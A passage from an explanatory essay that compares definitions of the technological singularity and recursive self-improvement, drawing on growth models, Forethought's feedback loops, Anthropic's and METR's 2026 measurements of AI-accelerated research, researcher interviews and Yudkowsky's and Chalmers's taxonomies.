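The readings differ in how much autonomy they require. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, so AI-assisted research does not qualify, however much it speeds up progress. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes even cases in which people still do almost all the work. It also includes both an AI that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system, so its definition covers all four readings.

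*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) takes an intermediate position. Its definition covers processes that can involve AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. One AI does not have to rewrite itself. The paper uses "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for cases where AI systems do much of the work with limited human direction. Even those systems could depend on human infrastructure, which seems sensible because people will be supplying the chips and electricity for a long time. A definition that requires autonomy has to specify which human contributions would disqualify a system.

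None of the four readings requires progress to accelerate. An AI that built a slightly better successor every year, always at the same pace, would qualify, and Ord explicitly includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, also require a system to improve its capacity to improve itself. They use three levels from Yampolskiy's 2015 work. A program at the lowest level changes its own code without necessarily getting better, as some computer viruses do. In weak recursive self-improvement, a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, and its gains diminish. In the strong form, it also gets better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong form.

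But a growing ability to make improvements does not guarantee that progress accelerates either. If each AI is 10% better at research than the one before, but each improvement is 20% harder to find than the last, progress slows.

| Reading | Must it be autonomous? | Must it accelerate? |
|---|---|---|
| A program rewrites itself | Yes, in making the changes | No, though the strong form must get better at improving |
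| An AI builds its successor | Yes, in Anthropic's definition | No |
| AI does part of the research | No | No |
| An industry speeds itself up | No | No, though Sienicki and Sienicki require each cycle to add capacity |

A broad definition suits researchers who want to study the process from its beginnings, because AI is likely to take over research gradually, with no obvious day on which it starts improving itself without human help. The definition is much less useful for identifying the singularity. Programmers have long used software to write better software, and one researcher interviewed about AI self-improvement pointed out that any AI already involves some automatic optimisation of code. If that were enough, the singularity would have begun decades ago. People who accept the broad definition therefore need to add a condition about speed to define an intelligence explosion.

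### Whether the improver has improved

The stricter definition needs its own test, because a record of gains doesn't show whether each model is better than the last at finding improvements. Suppose an AI finds a way to train the next model with 10% less computing power, the next model finds a further 5%, and the one after that finds 2.5%. Each model might be worse than the last at finding savings, or each might be better but have few savings left to find.

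*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a "swap test" for whether a later improver is better at improving systems than an earlier one. Researchers give both improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the two successors on tasks that were not used in development. If the later improver produces the better successor, it is better at improving. To show that the gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that the advantage grows.

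Few studies run this test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng read 114 studies in full, 90 of which described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four compared earlier and later procedures from identical starting points on equal budgets. Only 22% of the 90 checked the results of two or more complete reruns, so many of the reported successes could have been due to luck. The audit also cites a system that learned by playing against itself and judged its own answers. It accepted more and more of them, but the share of correct answers did not change.

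A larger survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found a similar concentration on modest forms of the idea. Nearly all of the papers study what it calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard and people check the results. In the open-ended kind, the system also changes the standard or the process by which it improves, and very few papers attempt this without human review. The systems improve most where the check is most reliable. Formal proof checkers are the most reliable, and a model's unaided judgment of its own work is the least.

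The survey is better evidence of where researchers are active than of what their systems can do. It sorted papers mainly by keywords in titles and abstracts, one person made the corrections, and 74% of the papers dated from 2026. It also left out any work the leading companies chose not to publish.

Zhang and colleagues offer a deeper explanation for why self-improvement loops stall, based on John von Neumann's work on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann thought that a machine below some critical size can only make something simpler than itself, but that above that size the process "can become explosive". Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar threshold for AI. To improve itself completely, a system needs an adequate description of its own workings, which it can run, examine and change. They use a theorem from the theory of computation to prove that such programs can exist. They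 also prove that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement. They judge that current language models have only a partial form of this self-description.

This threshold matters most for a program that rewrites itself. An AI that builds a successor may not need to understand its own mind, just as the engineers who built today's models did not need to understand their own brains. It could work on the training code, which specifies how to make a model but not how the finished model thinks. Zhang and colleagues would still require an adequate description of whatever is being improved, but if that is a company's research process, the company's own files contain part of the description.

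### When research runs away

Whether a self-improvement loop accelerates depends on how much better AI gets when the effort put into improving it doubles. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, sets the threshold at one doubling of output for each doubling of input. Above that threshold, each round of progress comes faster than the last.

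To see why, suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of the software's efficiency then lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, and suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

If r = 1.2, efficiency doubles each time total research grows by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78. Each doubling therefore needs 1.78 times as much new research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are available to do it, so it takes 1.78/2, or about 89%, of the time the previous doubling took.

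If r = 0.8, each doubling needs 2^(1/0.8) ≈ 2.38 times as much research as the one before. The workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes 19% longer than the last.

| Doubling of efficiency | Years it takes, r = 1.2 | Total years, r = 1.2 | Years it takes, r = 0.8 | Total years, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 5th | 0.63 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 7.3 |
| 10th | 0.35 | 6.3 | 4.76 | 24.6 |
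| 20th | 0.11 | 8.3 | 26.9 | 164 |

With r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take 9.2 years in total. With r = 0.8, efficiency also grows without limit and AI does all the work, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Both cases are recursive self-improvement by nearly every definition above, but only the first produces runaway growth.

A standard model from economics, which Ord uses, separates the forces behind r:

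dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 when researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work, and β is larger the faster good ideas become harder to find. If AI supplies all the labour on a fixed amount of computing power C, then L = C·A. Substituting this gives a growth rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β), which is the growth equation from the start of the report with k = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means that r, the ratio λ/β, is greater than 1.

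Ord points out that in this model, A measures efficiency rather than intelligence. The model describes a rapidly growing supply of AI researchers, who need not be smarter than the first ones. He regards this as something like a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on becoming smarter.

He also argues that models like this make infinite growth look too easy because they treat improvement as continuous. Each round of a real loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. It can be seconds for an AI that rewrites the software around it, months for training a new model, or decades for inventing a new way to make chips. As with the chip delays in a speed explosion, any fixed minimum rules out infinite growth at a finite date, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, the generation time shrinks too slowly, no matter how large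 the gains are. If each round takes half as long as the last, growth becomes infinite at a finite date even when every round adds the same fixed amount.

In the table's r = 1.2 case, the thirteenth doubling takes three months, about as long as Davidson and colleagues estimate for training a leading model. Later doublings could come faster only if training took less time or each new model brought more than one doubling. Ord suggests that an explosion might therefore go through phases, with growth speeding up while AI shortens the loop, settling into a fast exponential once the loop can get no shorter, and leveling off as AI approaches some limit.

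This makes a runaway loop hard to recognise from its early results. Ord concludes that returns over a limited period cannot show whether a process will eventually explode, even if monthly gains rise from 10% to 20% to 30%.

### Forethought's three loops

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops through which the AI industry can speed itself up. AI can improve the software used to make AI, including training methods and data. It can do the design and research work at chip companies, which makes the chips better. It can also control robots that build and run chip factories, which increases the number of chips.

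| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Further room for growth in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | About 50% | 10¹³ times |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring new designs into factories and build up a stock | About 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | 10⁵ times, or 10¹⁴ with all the Sun's energy |

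"Effective computing power" here counts better software as if it were extra hardware. A factor of 10¹³ is about 43 doublings. If the past relationship between computing power and ability continues, that would be roughly four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The loops with longer delays are more likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything that goes into a chip factory, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, and any improvement in the robots pushes the loop above the dividing line. Raw materials could become scarcer, although innovation has more than made up for that in the past. The software loop relies on research, where returns are less certain. The central estimate for software is 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of thinking effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes both cases in the worked example, as well as much worse and much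 better ones.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software first and chip production last, so a stall in the software loop would not rule out a later explosion. They estimate a chance of about 75% that software and chip technology would accelerate together, and about 90% that all three loops together would. These estimates are judgements informed by historical data and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

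Davidson and colleagues do not set a speed at which progress becomes an intelligence explosion. They say one could happen without sustained acceleration, if replacing human researchers made progress much faster and it then continued at the new pace. Chalmers's argument, by contrast, depends on gains that continue through many generations. If progress became ten times faster and stayed at that pace, it would meet Davidson and colleagues' definition, but whether it led to superintelligence would depend on how far away superintelligence was.

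### Automated research at Anthropic

In its account of its own research, Anthropic distinguishes carrying out research from deciding what to research. By spring 2026, its model Claude had become very good at carrying out research.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 | Counts lines, whatever their importance |
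| Speed-up Claude achieved in code that trains a small AI model | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April 2026 | People fixed the goal in advance |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% in late 2025 | 76% in May 2026 | Another copy of Claude judged success |
| Claude's next research step judged better than the researcher's | 51% in November 2025 | 64% in April 2026 | Covers only moments when the researcher had gone off course |

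A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the training code four times faster, so Claude was well past human level at that task. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. No real training run became 52 times faster.

The last row is the closest to research judgement, but it is the weakest evidence. It covers 129 moments that Anthropic chose because the researcher was about to take a detour, and Claude often suggested a better move. In another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

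In another experiment, Claude-based agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. This work clearly meets Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement but does not meet Anthropic's.

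Anthropic argues that progress could compound even if Claude never learned to choose good problems. Most advances in AI are incremental, and if choosing directions takes only a few per cent of the work, people can do that while Claude does the rest. But the human share limits the speed-up. If choosing directions takes 5% of the work and AI does the other 95% instantly, research becomes at most 20 times faster, because people still need the same time to choose. Anthropic discusses this limit, known in computing as Amdahl's law, and reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

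### METR's measurements

METR's assessment of Anthropic is more informative about the whole process because it measures how fast the models improved rather than how active the researchers were. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, since October 2025, scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The acceleration was not due to faster growth in computing power, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

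Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and a company does not necessarily speed up as much as its individual staff do. The two figures could both be right. If AI made 55% of the essential work 12 times faster and did not change the speed of the rest, the work as a whole would take half as long.

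The estimate is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The index also measures tasks that are easy to mark, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could explain the scores by a single jump. Lasting acceleration becomes the better explanation when the unreleased models are included.

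Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could show other developers how to go faster.

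Even a firm estimate that the pace had doubled would not show a runaway feedback loop, because a permanent one-time increase in speed looks the same in a single year as the start of continuous acceleration. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study. AI at Anthropic was still mainly an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

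The main figure in METR's better-known chart of task lengths is the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic reports that this was about four minutes for its best model in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. METR could only estimate at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview because the test had too few longer tasks. The time it took for the task length to double had fallen from about seven months to about four.

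The trend seems more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in task length may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

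In November 2026 METR extended its tests with longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of its update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the models' failure at it is direct evidence against the view that AI could already run the whole loop. It also agrees with the company data that Naam used.

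The ability to complete longer tasks would not by itself amount to an intelligence explosion. Ord compares task length to the average time between a machine's failures. A system that never failed at the kinds of task in the test would have an infinite task length, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might be far more capable.

### What AI researchers expect

People who build AI systems disagree about where this will lead. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the evidence from Anthropic existed.

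Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which AI gets better at coding, then takes on research tasks, and eventually does research by itself. Twenty considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about how hard it is to automate AI research and what happens afterward. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through gradual improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles, and one doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a field.

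In 16 interviews, interviewees expressed some doubt about explosive growth on technical grounds. Limited computing power was the most common constraint, raised in 11 interviews. Very few interviewees rejected recursive self-improvement altogether. The paper reports in one place that all but one accepted the possibility and in another that two clearly dismissed it.

Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and most of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could already produce many ideas, and that the real difficulty would be telling good ones from bad. Anthropic's 2026 data and METR's new tests both fit the majority's expectation quite well.

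One researcher at a leading company objected to treating self-improvement as something that does not happen today and then suddenly works. He thought it was "much more gradual". Another participant, a forecaster, thought that the more concrete a threshold is, the less it has to do with the explosion that people worry about.

These numbers come from only 25 people, so they cannot represent the whole field. Only one in seven of those invited took part, and the interviewers found ten participants through personal contacts and recommendations. Both groups also had reasons to lean the way they did. Participants said academics who discuss an intelligence explosion risk looking like cranks, while companies that depend on investors have an incentive to exaggerate.

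### The sceptics' case

Thorstad, who criticised Chalmers's growth assumptions, does not deny that AI can help to improve AI, but in *Against the singularity hypothesis* he doubts that this would quickly produce machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and that physical resources are limited. He also doubts that a large increase in computing power or in the number of improvements brings an equally large increase in intelligence.

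The exponent β in the equation above already allows for ideas getting harder to find. The diminishing returns Thorstad points to therefore slow research but do not settle whether it accelerates, because AI can also multiply the number of researchers. That depends on whether λ exceeds β. Forethought's estimates slightly favour acceleration, but their range is so wide that Thorstad could easily be right about software. He could also be right about bottlenecks, since human code review already slows Anthropic down. The evidence from 2026 shows that research could go perhaps twice as fast despite these obstacles, which is a far smaller increase than the one Thorstad doubts.

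In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues on more empirical grounds that no system had shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement by November 2025, sixty years after Good's argument. In his account, experiments gave modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. People had invented every major new design, and progress followed from growth in computing power that people controlled, with no sign of a break in the trend. He added that yearly research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion since 2020, while annual gains on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6.

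The shrinking test gains are weak evidence, because MMLU scores can't exceed 100% and gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. Rising costs don't show that AI is failing to help with research either, because a company might well spend more on research that has become more productive.

His claim that nothing had broken the trend is now out of date, at least for Anthropic, where METR found that progress sped up without faster growth in computing power. AI also contributes far more to the research than it did when he wrote. His claim about autonomy has held up better. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still found that self-improvement loops soon level off without outside feedback, and that even the most sophisticated systems depend on tests that people designed. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions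 to training a model.

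## Whether the definitions describe the same event

Two people who agree on how to measure intelligence and what counts as self-improvement may still mean different events by "the singularity", and sometimes one writer describes two. In his 1993 essay, Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the singularity, but a few pages later he called the "intellectual runaway" its essence. If engineers built one superhuman mind that never led to a better one, the singularity would have happened under the first description but not under the second.

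### Yudkowsky's three schools

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to separate the uses of "singularity". He found three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
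| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which will make the future different in kind | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can build better technology for making minds smarter | The process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits |

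The core claims support one another. If each change speeds up the next, the technology to improve minds will probably arrive sooner than people expect. Improved minds would then speed up technology further, and the world they shaped would be stranger than one full of new gadgets. Someone can accept all of these claims without committing to a particular growth curve or date.

The strong claims tend to contradict each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who predicts the computers of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If such AI arrives in 2045 and computing speed has been doubling every two years, the forecaster would expect 27 more doublings by 2099, making computers about 134 million times as fast as in 2045.

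This is far too slow if the strong explosion claim is right, because once machines are the designers, progress depends on the speed of transistors rather than neurons. In an idealised speed explosion, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so all 27 doublings would be over by 2049. If the strong event-horizon claim is right, the forecaster cannot justify any figure, because superhuman designers might use matter in ways that nobody would describe as building faster chips.

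The two claims that rule out the forecast also conflict with each other. One is that smarter minds will rapidly produce superintelligence, which is itself a prediction about what those minds will do. The other is that the future is absolutely unpredictable. A defender can soften the conflict by predicting only how capable the machines will become, much as a weak chess player can predict that a strong program will win without knowing its moves, but even that prediction means giving up the claim of absolute unpredictability.

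The gap between a core claim and its strong version can be large. In Yudkowsky's chain reaction, each improvement in intelligence has to set off more than one further improvement of similar size, on average. If each sets off 0.9, the process dies out after a total of ten improvements, including the first. If each sets off 1.1, the fiftieth round after the first improvement contains about 117, and the number per round keeps growing. The core claim, that smarter minds help to make minds smarter, is true in both cases.

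Danaylov thinks Vinge belongs equally to the event-horizon and intelligence-explosion schools, and the two "essences" in Vinge's 1993 essay support this view.

### Chalmers's three senses

Chalmers sorted the uses of "singularity" by how much they require. The loose sense requires only fast change with unpredictable consequences, the moderate sense requires an intelligence explosion, and the strict sense requires infinite speed and intelligence.

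An intelligence explosion that levelled off at a thousand times the human level would be a singularity in the moderate sense but not the strict one. If ordinary engineers using ordinary tools disrupted every industry within a decade, that could be a singularity only in the loose sense.

Chalmers suggests that the moderate sense is "perhaps" the core one. He doesn't argue for this at length, but the choice is reasonable. The strict sense requires infinite progress, which physics almost certainly forbids. Sandberg could name only one theory, Tipler's version of the Omega Point, that might treat such progress as plausible. The loose sense is too broad, since it arguably describes much of the twentieth century.

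Chalmers calls Yudkowsky's scheme useful, but his own loose sense of the term combines accelerating change with unpredictability, two ideas Yudkowsky wanted to keep apart. Neither scheme has a category for a general AI that never improves itself, or for a change in consciousness. Sandberg's list of nine meanings comes closer to covering these cases. It includes the emergence of superintelligence by any route and a "phase transition" to new forms of organisation, under which he places Teilhard de Chardin.

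### Six imagined cases

The differences are easier to see in cases where some of the usual ingredients are missing. Here are six:

- Engineers build a general AI that matches a skilled adult at every cognitive task, but neither it nor anyone else ever builds a better one.
- A narrow research system gets better and better at designing its own successors, but it can do little else.
- Biologists greatly improve human intelligence without any help from AI. The enhanced people think better but feel much as they did before.
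- Uploaded people think a million times faster than they used to, and are otherwise unchanged.
- A superintelligent machine exists and has no experiences.
- People gradually join their brains to machines over thirty years. They understand each change as it comes, and their experience deepens.

The table shows which definitions would count each case as a singularity.

| Case | Arrival of general AI | Prediction horizon | Intelligence explosion | Accelerating change | Deeper consciousness |
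|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI that never improves | Yes | No | No | If it is cheap and plentiful | No |
| Narrow self-improving system | No | Doubtful | Only within its field | If its results spread quickly | No |
| Enhanced humans, no AI | No | Yes, for everyone else | If AI is not essential and each round is quick | If they speed up technology enough | No |
| Faster human-like minds | Yes, unless it requires superintelligence | Yes, in a weak sense | No | Yes, unless physical experiments hold them back | No |
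| Superintelligence without experience | Yes | Yes | If earlier machines produced it | Very likely | No |
| Gradual merger | If merged people count as AI | Only for people who stay out | If each upgrade speeds up the next | If thirty years is fast enough | Yes |

A general AI that never improves is no smarter than the people around it, so it creates no prediction horizon. Whether it transforms human life depends on its price. Sandberg describes an economic model by Robin Hanson in which machines become cheap enough to replace workers. Growth becomes at least ten times faster, and the economy doubles in months rather than years, partly because factories can build machine workers on demand, without waiting for them to grow up. The model assumes that computers keep getting cheaper, but not that a faster-growing economy speeds up technology. So a general AI that stopped getting smarter might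 still bring about the singularity as Kurzweil defined it in 2005, simply because there were so many machines.

The narrow research system is the hardest case to classify. It improves itself at an accelerating rate but never becomes superintelligent, so the result might be an explosion in programming and little else. It is also doubtful whether so narrow a system has the superhuman intellect that Vinge's horizon requires, since there may be no single scale on which to rank it against people. This situation might not last long, though, because a system that good at AI research could well build a general successor.

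People who otherwise agree on what the singularity is disagree about whether enhanced humans could cause it. Vinge lists biological improvement among his routes to the singularity, and Yudkowsky's example of the feedback loop involves people with brain–computer interfaces who use their extra intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. A definition that requires AI to improve AI excludes both cases.

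Chalmers classifies enhanced humans by what the enhancement is made of. He counts people with implants or other nonbiological parts in their cognitive systems as artificial and measures them against present-day humans, so they are AI+ if they are intelligent enough. Raising people's intelligence far enough with electronics would therefore produce AI+, but the same increase achieved with genes would not. This stipulation is workable, but it is hard to believe that the difference would matter much to history.

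The faster minds are as general as people, so they qualify as general AI if an upload counts as artificial. They are no smarter than people, so they are not superintelligent. The prediction horizon is weak because outsiders could understand events afterwards. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence relied on such weakly superhuman minds. He thought strong superhumanity was a better guide to the world after the singularity. Nobody's experience becomes deeper in this case, because the uploads just have the same sort of thoughts faster.

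The superintelligence without experience satisfies the most definitions. Whether it also involves an intelligence explosion depends on whether earlier machines designed it.

Superintelligence could even arrive without any acceleration. In what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate. If people range from 100 to 110 on some scale, and machines start at zero and gain two points a year, the machines stay below everyone for fifty years and then pass the entire human range in five. Sandberg quotes Vinge's remark that computers probably will be as smart as humans someday, "but only briefly". People might experience this steady rise as a sudden leap, because they notice small differences in ability near their own level but miss them further down.

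The gradual merger is the only case that meets the consciousness definition, and only people who stay out of it have a prediction horizon. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) suggested that amplifying human intelligence might let researchers keep pace with events as the runaway approached. This might not slow the transition, but it could allow some thought and control.

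Whether the merger counts as a singularity also depends on how long it takes. Sandberg notes that a singularity could unfold at the speed of computers, of hardware development, of human lives or of history. In his talk, Vinge allowed for both a "hard takeoff" of perhaps less than 100 hours and a "soft takeoff" lasting years, whose start and end people might dispute. Wood's definition on Transpolitica allows about a decade, so thirty years would be too long.

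None of the six cases satisfies every definition. Accelerating change is the only definition that no case fails outright, because it refers to effects regardless of their cause. Five of the cases fail the consciousness definition outright.

### Which definitions entail others

Very few of the definitions entail one another. An intelligence explosion ends in superintelligence, so if it happens in machines, it entails the arrival of superintelligent AI. That in turn entails the arrival of general AI, unless general AI must be able to do every cognitive task, because a superintelligence may still be weak at a few. Vinge's prediction horizon entails that smarter-than-human minds exist, because he defines it as caused by them, but those minds need not be machines.

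None of these entailments holds in reverse. No other definition entails the one based on consciousness, and it entails none of the others. Nor does any other definition strictly entail accelerating change, because a superintelligence that only proved theorems nobody used would leave ordinary life much as it was.

The other links are only probable. Sandberg observed that some meanings of the word may imply others, but that writers often conflate things that would probably, though not necessarily, happen in parallel. A definition by the futurist John Smart, which Danaylov quotes, does this. Smart expects technology to develop autonomously, to surpass the human mind, or to improve itself almost instantly, and adds that if only one of these happens at first, the others will soon follow. That last claim needs an argument, but Smart makes it part of the definition.

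Rapid progress in hardware may not produce smarter machines, even though the link sounds almost certain. In a 2005 talk, Vinge imagined a pessimistic law under which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Hardware a million times as powerful as some baseline would then support software only twice as effective as hardware a thousand times as powerful would, and computers could improve for decades without producing a superhuman mind.

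In the familiar story, general AI arrives, improves itself and finally carries humanity into a higher form of consciousness. Joining these into one story takes at least six extra premises:

1. Developers, or the AI itself, can extend the method that produced general AI, and they choose to do so.
2. Each gain in intelligence increases the ability to design the next system by enough to keep the process going.
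3. The abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rise along with the ability to design AI.
4. Laboratories, companies and governments let the resulting systems change the world quickly.
5. Engineers can connect human brains to these systems, people want to be connected, and whoever is in control by then allows it.
6. The added machinery takes part in experience, and more of it makes experience deeper.

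Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion covers roughly the first three. The last three concern institutions, medicine and the nature of consciousness, so proving that machines could improve themselves would do little to support them.

A person could think each of the six premises is probably true and still think they are probably not all true. For illustration, if each premise has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is about 26%. At 90% each, it is 53%.

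The speed of the transition is a separate question from its mechanism. AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, notes that a hard takeoff, in which superintelligence arrives suddenly, does not require recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky came to think that ordinary improvement by human researchers might produce large enough leaps before self-improvement could. The AI researcher Paul Christiano takes nearly the opposite position. He predicts a slow takeoff but considers an intelligence explosion very likely, which implies that an explosion could begin gradually.

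### Whether to keep the word

Some writers have stopped using the term because it has so many meanings. According to AISafety.info, people have used it inconsistently, and researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, no longer use it much. They tend to talk about an "intelligence explosion" or a "takeoff" instead. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) replaced "singularity" with more precise terms because it had acquired an "aura of techno-utopian connotations" and many unrelated senses. Yudkowsky advises readers of his website to "forget the word". He says it had a much narrower meaning when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded, and that the kind of singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law.

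Yudkowsky's post about the three schools illustrates the damage with someone who reads a blog post about a newspaper article about the singularity. This reader picks up none of the three theses and comes away thinking that some "crazy nerds" expect an unspecified huge event, which isn't specific enough to agree or disagree with.

Yudkowsky also objects to definitions that have no argument behind them. His example is an old definition from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, who defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He says a school of thought needs premises and conclusions, and he asks what makes this moment interesting, apart from its definition, and what would follow from it.

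This objection sets a high standard for definitions. People can recognise an eclipse from its definition, even though the definition contains no theory of eclipses. But the objection is fair when someone presents a definition as a discovery.

The Extropians' idea can also meet it with some help. Sandberg describes a model in which there is a limited amount to discover about nature, K, and knowledge X grows at the rate

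dX/dt = r·(K − X)·X

where r is a constant. Growth is slow at first because people know little to build on, and slow at the end because there is little left to find. With K = 100, the rate is 900r when X is 10, peaks at 2,500r when X is 50, and is back to 900r when X is 90. On this model the singularity is a brief passage from knowing very little to knowing nearly everything, after which discovery dries up. That is a substantive claim with a consequence that people could one day check, and it contradicts Kurzweil's expectation that one method will keep replacing another.

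The replacement terms also cause confusion. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes several competing meanings of "takeoff". Hanson's "slow" takeoff, for example, is partly about whether one AI project pulls far ahead of the rest, a separate question from how fast AI improves overall. According to AISafety.info, Christiano's "slow takeoff" ends in hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a finite date, and few people would guess that from the name. "Intelligence explosion" is more precise, though writers disagree about whether it requires progress to keep accelerating.

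Another option is to return to the term's mathematical meaning. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "singular growth" only for growth towards a vertical asymptote, the line that a curve approaches as it goes to infinity. This definition is clear, but under it none of the six imagined cases, as described, would be a singularity.

Most people who use the word agree, despite differences over the details, that technology will cause a break in history after which the present human condition does not simply continue. That agreement is the case for keeping the word. Sandberg finds this theme in both Ulam's sentence and Good's argument. In 2005, Vinge considered the printing press, agriculture and fire as comparisons, and thought that the rise of humans within the animal kingdom was perhaps the closest. "Intelligence explosion" refers to one process that might cause such a break, and "takeoff"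 to the path it might take. Neither term names the break itself or suits someone who expects it to come from a slow merger.

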